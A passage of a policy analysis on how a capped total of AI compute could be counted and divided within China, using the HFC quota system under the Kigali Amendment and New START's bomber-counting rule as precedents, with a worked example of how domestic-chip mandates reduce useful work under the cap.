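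China already divides an internationally agreed total in this way. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate by very different amounts, and converts them into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent using a fixed factor for each gas. China's baseline is 1.853 billion tonnes for production and 905 million for use, and both must fall 10% by 2029, according to its national plan for complying with the protocol, *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030年）*. The government issues each producer an annual quota.

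In 2026, a producer may apply to convert part of its quota for one gas into quota for another, according to SunSirs' *2026 Production Quotas for Second- and Third-Generation Refrigerants Issued in China* (2025). Its total quota in carbon dioxide terms must not rise, and its approved quota for the second gas can grow by at most 30%. A tonne of HFC-143a counts as 4,470 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so a producer that gave up 1,000 tonnes of HFC-143a could make about 6,600 more tonnes of HFC-32, if the 30% limit allowed it. The condition on the total would also solve the problem of B's 910Bs, because B could exchange H200s for 910Bs only if its peak capacity stayed the same.

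The environment ministry also adjusts quotas for domestic reasons. According to the appliance industry association CHEAA, it raised the 2026 quota for HFC-32, which most Chinese home air conditioners use, to ease shortages and stabilise prices for appliance makers. It cut the quotas for three other gases. The first allocation plan, for 2024, stressed continuity for companies, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*. If Beijing took the same approach to chips, it would probably start from existing holdings, which would reward any user that had stocked up.

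Chinese regulators look for producers that exceed their quotas by using automated monitoring, comparing data between agencies and visiting sites, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*. The national plan also requires some large chemical plants to connect automatic monitors to a state platform, which is close to what metered operations would need. However, gas production is easier to control than chips in one respect, because it takes place in chemical plants that can't easily move, while a chip can change hands and keep working for years.

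### One warhead per bomber

The unit for the international count can be inexact as long as both sides can check it. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, openly used such a unit. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the actual number on each missile. But it counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, even though American bombers could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

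The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains why. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so an inspector would have found none, and the negotiators chose an arbitrary number instead. The earlier START I had counted an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as 10 warheads and its Soviet counterpart as eight. The same type of American bomber could therefore count as 10 warheads under START I and one under New START, without any change to the aircraft.

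Under the rule, fifty bombers with room for 20 cruise missiles each would count as 50 weapons, though they could carry 1,000. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that, because of its counting rules, the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers in total, so neither could exploit the rule by adding bombers indefinitely. A limit on memory bandwidth could similarly restrain the use of chips that do more than their peak speed suggests.

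START I's rule for counting missile warheads is an even closer parallel to counting chips by peak speed. Each side multiplied its missiles of each type by the warhead number listed in an agreed database, usually the most that type had carried in tests. A missile carrying fewer warheads still counted in full. A side could lower the number only through an agreed procedure that removed warheads from every missile of that type at a base. By analogy, a chip model could receive a lower factor if its maker permanently disabled part of every chip, but not because one owner used its chips badly.

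Article II of New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) also gave each party the right to determine the composition and structure of its own forces. Washington could move warheads from submarines to land-based missiles without Moscow's consent, just as Beijing could move H100-equivalents from B to A. Under Article V, either party could raise a new kind of weapon in a joint commission. A chip agreement would need its commission much more often because new chips appear every year.

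The New START precedent is limited because the United States and Russia both had bombers and so both benefited from the lenient rule, while any overcount of domestic chips would fall almost entirely on China. China could respond by asking for a higher cap instead of lower factors. Washington and Beijing would then negotiate one number openly, and the United States would know exactly how much it had conceded. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*).

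### How the cap and the domestic chip rules conflict

Without a cap, an operator that has to use weaker chips can compensate by installing more of them, at the cost of money, electricity and space. A cap on peak capacity removes this option. Every H100-equivalent that the operator fills with a low-yield chip is then unavailable for a better one. If d is the domestic share of capacity:

useful work = cap × (imported utilisation − d × (imported utilisation − domestic utilisation))

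With a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, utilisation of 40% and 30%, and as many imported chips as users wanted, the results are:

| Domestic share of capacity | Useful work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40,000 |
| 50% | 35,000 |
| 80% | 32,000 |
| 100% | 30,000 |

An 80% requirement would reduce the work users could do by a fifth, the equivalent of 8,000 H100s. Without a cap, they could make up the difference by adding about 35,000 910Cs. Under the cap, they would have to improve their software or accept the loss.

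The cap also gives private firms a reason to discard domestic chips first. Before it applies, domestic chips make up 60% of A and B's combined capacity. With equal peak shares, B gives up all its 910Bs, and the domestic share falls to 50%. This incentive would conflict with the state's pressure on users to buy domestic chips. Correcting the factors internally would remove it, because at the assumed utilisation rates a 910B would then give B as much work per unit of allowance as an H200.

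Chipmakers would lose too. One purpose of the domestic chip rules is to give Huawei and its rivals a large market, but once users reached the cap, they could install new chips only to replace old ones. If the cap equalled the 1.82 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China, Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone would be enough to replace nearly half of that stock.

This conflict might not arise at first if the cap were set well above China's stock. The cap would not bind, and the supply of domestic chips would matter more than the size of anyone's allowance. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited local chip production could hold back the proposed national network. If A couldn't buy enough 910Cs to fill its allowance, a larger allowance wouldn't help it.

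If the DeepSeek tests are representative, a rule that pushed companies to generate answers on 950DTs would help China get more out of a peak-based cap. Requiring domestic chips conflicts most with that goal in large training runs on chips such as the 910C, when utilisation is lower than on Nvidia's chips.

Beijing could reduce the loss by relaxing the domestic chip rules for training but not for inference, as officials reportedly did with H200 imports in July. When A and B get equal shares of peak capacity, B gives up 10,000 working H200s while A fills its whole allowance with 910Cs. If A could take those H200s and retire 910Cs of equal peak capacity, total work would rise from the equivalent of 35,000 H100s to 36,000, and the count under the cap would stay at 100,000.
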